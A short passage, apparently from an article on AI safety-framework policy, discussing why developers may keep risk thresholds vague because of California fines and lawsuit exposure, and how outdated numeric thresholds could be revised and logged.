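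Legal exposure gives developers a reason to stay vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and violations are easier to prove when the framework uses numbers. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. Lawsuits by victims of an attack could cost far more, and a developer that had recorded a 9% estimate before releasing the model would have created evidence against itself. Some companies might prefer not to write estimates down unless lawmakers protect those that staff record in good faith.

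Numbers also go out of date. OpenAI dropped its twofold productivity test, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. A developer can revise an outdated number as long as it logs the change and applies both the old and new versions to its recent models. In the meantime, it could let staff add safeguards to a model below the threshold if they see a danger the drafters missed, but not let them waive safeguards for a model above it.
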